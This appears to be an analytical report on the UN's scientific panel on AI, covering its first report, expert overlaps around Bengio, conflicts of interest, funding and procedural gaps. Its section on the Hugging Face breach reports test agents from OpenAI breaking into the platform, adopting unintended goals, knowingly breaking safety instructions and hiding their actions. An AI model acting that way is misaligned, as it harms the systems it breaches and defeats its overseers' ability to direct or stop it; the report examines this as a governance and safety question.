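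Governments had five days to read the report before hearing its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Technology companies, academics and civil society were also due to take part (UN News, 2026). Under the resolution, the panel presents its report and the dialogue's co-chairs write a summary, but delegates do not vote on or approve the findings. A government that disliked the report therefore did not have to accept or reject it. The resolution calls for governments to agree "common understandings" only at the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, which will be a better test of whether they use the panel's work.

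### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel published its first brief on 21 September, about ten weeks after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of the findings, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory: a goal its developers did not intend, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that let it do so. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

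The panel drew two lessons from the breach. The immediate one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better isolation of test systems would largely fix the first problem, but the second might require a different way of training. One incident can show that agents have behaved this way in a real system, but not how often they will. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

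The announcement was less restrained and included the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Several members asked for calmer language the same day, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, a panel member who works for Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate.

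The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders gathering for the General Assembly could read it. This left less time for checking, and briefs already go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Because the panel does no testing of its own, it could assess the breach only from what the companies and outside investigators had disclosed. It would have less to assess if a company disclosed less.

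### The same chair and the same institute

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes Bengio's other posts. He has chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, although Kahl found no evidence that his term, which ran to 31 March 2026, was renewed. He sits on the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act, chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, and joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research. The same person has therefore served at least three assessment bodies, one at the UN, one in the EU and one sponsored by Britain.

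They also both draw on Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Mila houses part of the *International AI Safety Report*'s secretariat and states that several members of its community contributed to the UN report. This kind of overlap may affect a text more than a few shared names on two lists of 40 or 100 experts, because chairs and drafting staff decide what goes into a summary, while an ordinary member may comment on only one chapter.

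Overlap has some advantages. Bengio had published an evidence review in February, and that experience probably helped the UN panel finish its own by July. Governments can also compare two reports more easily if both use terms the same way. But readers may mistake agreement between the reports for independent confirmation. The UN panel's warning about waiting for clear evidence, for example, repeats what the *International AI Safety Report* had already called an "evidence dilemma".

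Suppose each body misjudges one question in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If they adopt the same expert's judgement on half of the questions and judge the rest independently, both will be wrong on 5.5% (half of 10% plus half of 1%). The second report is still worth having, but its agreement with the first is much weaker evidence than it looks.

A personal attack on Bengio, or his illness, would also affect several bodies at once. Of the two he has led, the UN panel is better prepared to lose him, because it has a second co-chair, can elect up to three vice-chairs, and could choose another co-chair from among its members. The *International AI Safety Report* made one person ultimately responsible for the text. Neither body could easily replace his reputation, which is part of why governments read what he signs.

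Kahl is more concerned with whether anyone checks how these posts affect each other. In 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, without competition, citing its relationship with the report's chair. The Alignment Project later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. British ministers answered that the advisory board plays no part in choosing grants, but they did not say what interests its members had declared. Kahl does not allege misconduct, but he complains that each institution examines its own decision and none has to show that it considered the others.

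### Ties to investors and employers

On 25 September, four days after the Hugging Face brief, Ahmed (2026) made a more serious charge in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*: that the "supposedly independent panel" had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Acknowledging a conflict means accepting that a member has an interest that could bias her judgement, but not that it changed what she wrote.

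The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, both when they are nominated and continuously if they are appointed. It does not bar people with conflicts from serving or require the UN to publish the declarations. According to Kahl, the UN assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal from work on a subject. He treats this as good practice, but outsiders can't check it without knowing who declared what and who withdrew from which discussion.

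Some ties of the kind Ahmed describes were almost unavoidable. A few donors pay for much of the world's AI safety research, and several of them own shares in AI companies. A panel that excluded everyone who had taken their money would lose many of the people who know the subject best. It might also lean towards company employees and salaried academics, who don't need such grants.

Evidence of donor influence would have to come from the text and its history, such as a finding that disappeared between drafts, a member who wrote about his own funder's company, or a pattern of harsher treatment for one company's rivals. The published conclusions are not clear evidence either way. The warning that safeguards are falling behind is awkward for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The brief dealt with OpenAI's own agents, and an investor in Anthropic might welcome criticism of OpenAI, but the breach was real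 and the panel had an obvious reason to study it. Salvaggio criticises the definition for sparing developers, but he traces it to earlier wording from the OECD and the EU, which would explain it without donor influence.

A company salary is a more direct tie than a grant from a shareholder. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. They include Barral and, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), a researcher at Microsoft. Before the negotiations ended, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested barring anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the main expert committee. Company experts could have joined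 working groups, with no more than three in each, so the panel could have drawn on their knowledge without giving them a say over the final report. The UN instead gave company experts full membership, within the cap of two per company.

### A secretariat without its own budget

The resolution gives the panel no new UN money. It asks the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, and ITU and UNESCO supply some of the staff. According to the UN, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

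*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a critique by researchers at Umeå in Sweden published by Tech Policy Press, lists the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. The researchers found no published amounts and no individual members' declarations, but accepted that this was not evidence that donors controlled the panel. Without amounts, nobody can calculate how concentrated the donations are, though with four donors the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, must lie between 0.25 and just under 1. The resolution calls for contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names without amounts only partly meets that aim.

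Because the AI panel relies on existing staff, it is hard for one country to defund directly. IPCC members could hold up the 2027 budget because the IPCC's plenary had to agree on it, while the AI panel has no such budget to block. But the United States owes the largest share of the UN's regular budget, so if it pays late, every office that might lend staff comes under financial pressure. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before he joined the Council, adds that UN agencies compete for shrinking donations. They fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own role at other agencies' expense.

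This competition could affect the panel because two of the agencies that staff it have their own AI programmes. In the week the panel published its report, news emerged that ITU was convening a separate commission on AI, whose members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic (Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*). The commission was due to meet in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the dialogue ended. ITU can help both groups without telling the scientists what to write, but its officials have to stay on good terms with companies whose products the panel assesses.

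### Scientific independence and political legitimacy

Oweke's main argument is that a panel like this needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that the two conflict. Governments consider the panel legitimate when they think it responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances, while scientists find it credible when they can see that it follows the evidence even where governments dislike the result. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but with too little, the panel may produce findings that no ministry uses.

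The IPCC deals with this by giving governments and scientists separate parts of the process. Negotiators disagreed over how far the AI panel should copy that arrangement. Developing countries wanted more say in nominations and a light channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel. Both groups wanted to keep technology companies at a distance.

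They avoided the dispute by leaving out the rules of procedure. The IPCC's member governments decide how it handles conflicts of interest, drafts and disagreements. The AI panel's chairs have to write such rules themselves, for 40 people who mostly meet online. Oweke also reports that governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone, but that office now coordinates it.

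After the February vote, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. The Umeå researchers complained in July that the preliminary report still did not explain how the panel settles its text when members disagree. They also questioned whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The resolution partly answers that concern, because it gives governments no right to approve a report, but it lets them question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The missing procedures are the more serious weakness, because readers cannot tell whether a sentence in the report reflects the view of all 40 members, a narrow majority or the chairs. Publishing the rules would take the panel very little effort.

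### A Chinese case for the United Nations

Some Chinese experts want the UN to do much more than host a scientific panel. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "United Nations-centered" system. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had attended the first IDAIS meeting, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge. Most of the contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes, and the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published it.

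Their argument starts, like the Bletchley declaration, from risks that cross borders. Countries and regions are writing a growing number of separate rules, and countries with few AI experts have little part in writing them. The contributors argue that only the UN includes everyone and can connect these efforts. They also criticise export controls, which they think have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them.

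They cite a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as evidence of urgency. The figures come from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, so part of the increase must reflect the growing number of journalists who write about AI. The argument about borders doesn't depend on these figures. The NeurIPS and Anthropic disputes of 2026 showed how abruptly one country's rules can cut off foreigners.

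The case for universal membership leaves open how much authority the UN should have. A body in which every country has a vote is slow to agree on limits, and the countries that build the most advanced systems could ignore it. China also has a national interest in the proposal. The United States lost the February vote by 117 to 2, which shows why China might prefer this forum to one that the United States and its allies run. American officials fear this when they speak of authoritarian influence. China has complicated its own case by proposing a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would add another institution to a field that Zeng and colleagues already consider fragmented.

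The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. Guterres, who sponsored the panel, will have left office by then. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for AI governance. The new Secretary-General cannot immediately replace the present members, whose terms run until February 2029, but will direct the offices that support them. To end the panel by a vote, the United States would need far more allies than it had in February. Governments that want more control could try to secure a formal role for themselves in the panel's procedures, as developing countries proposed in 2025.
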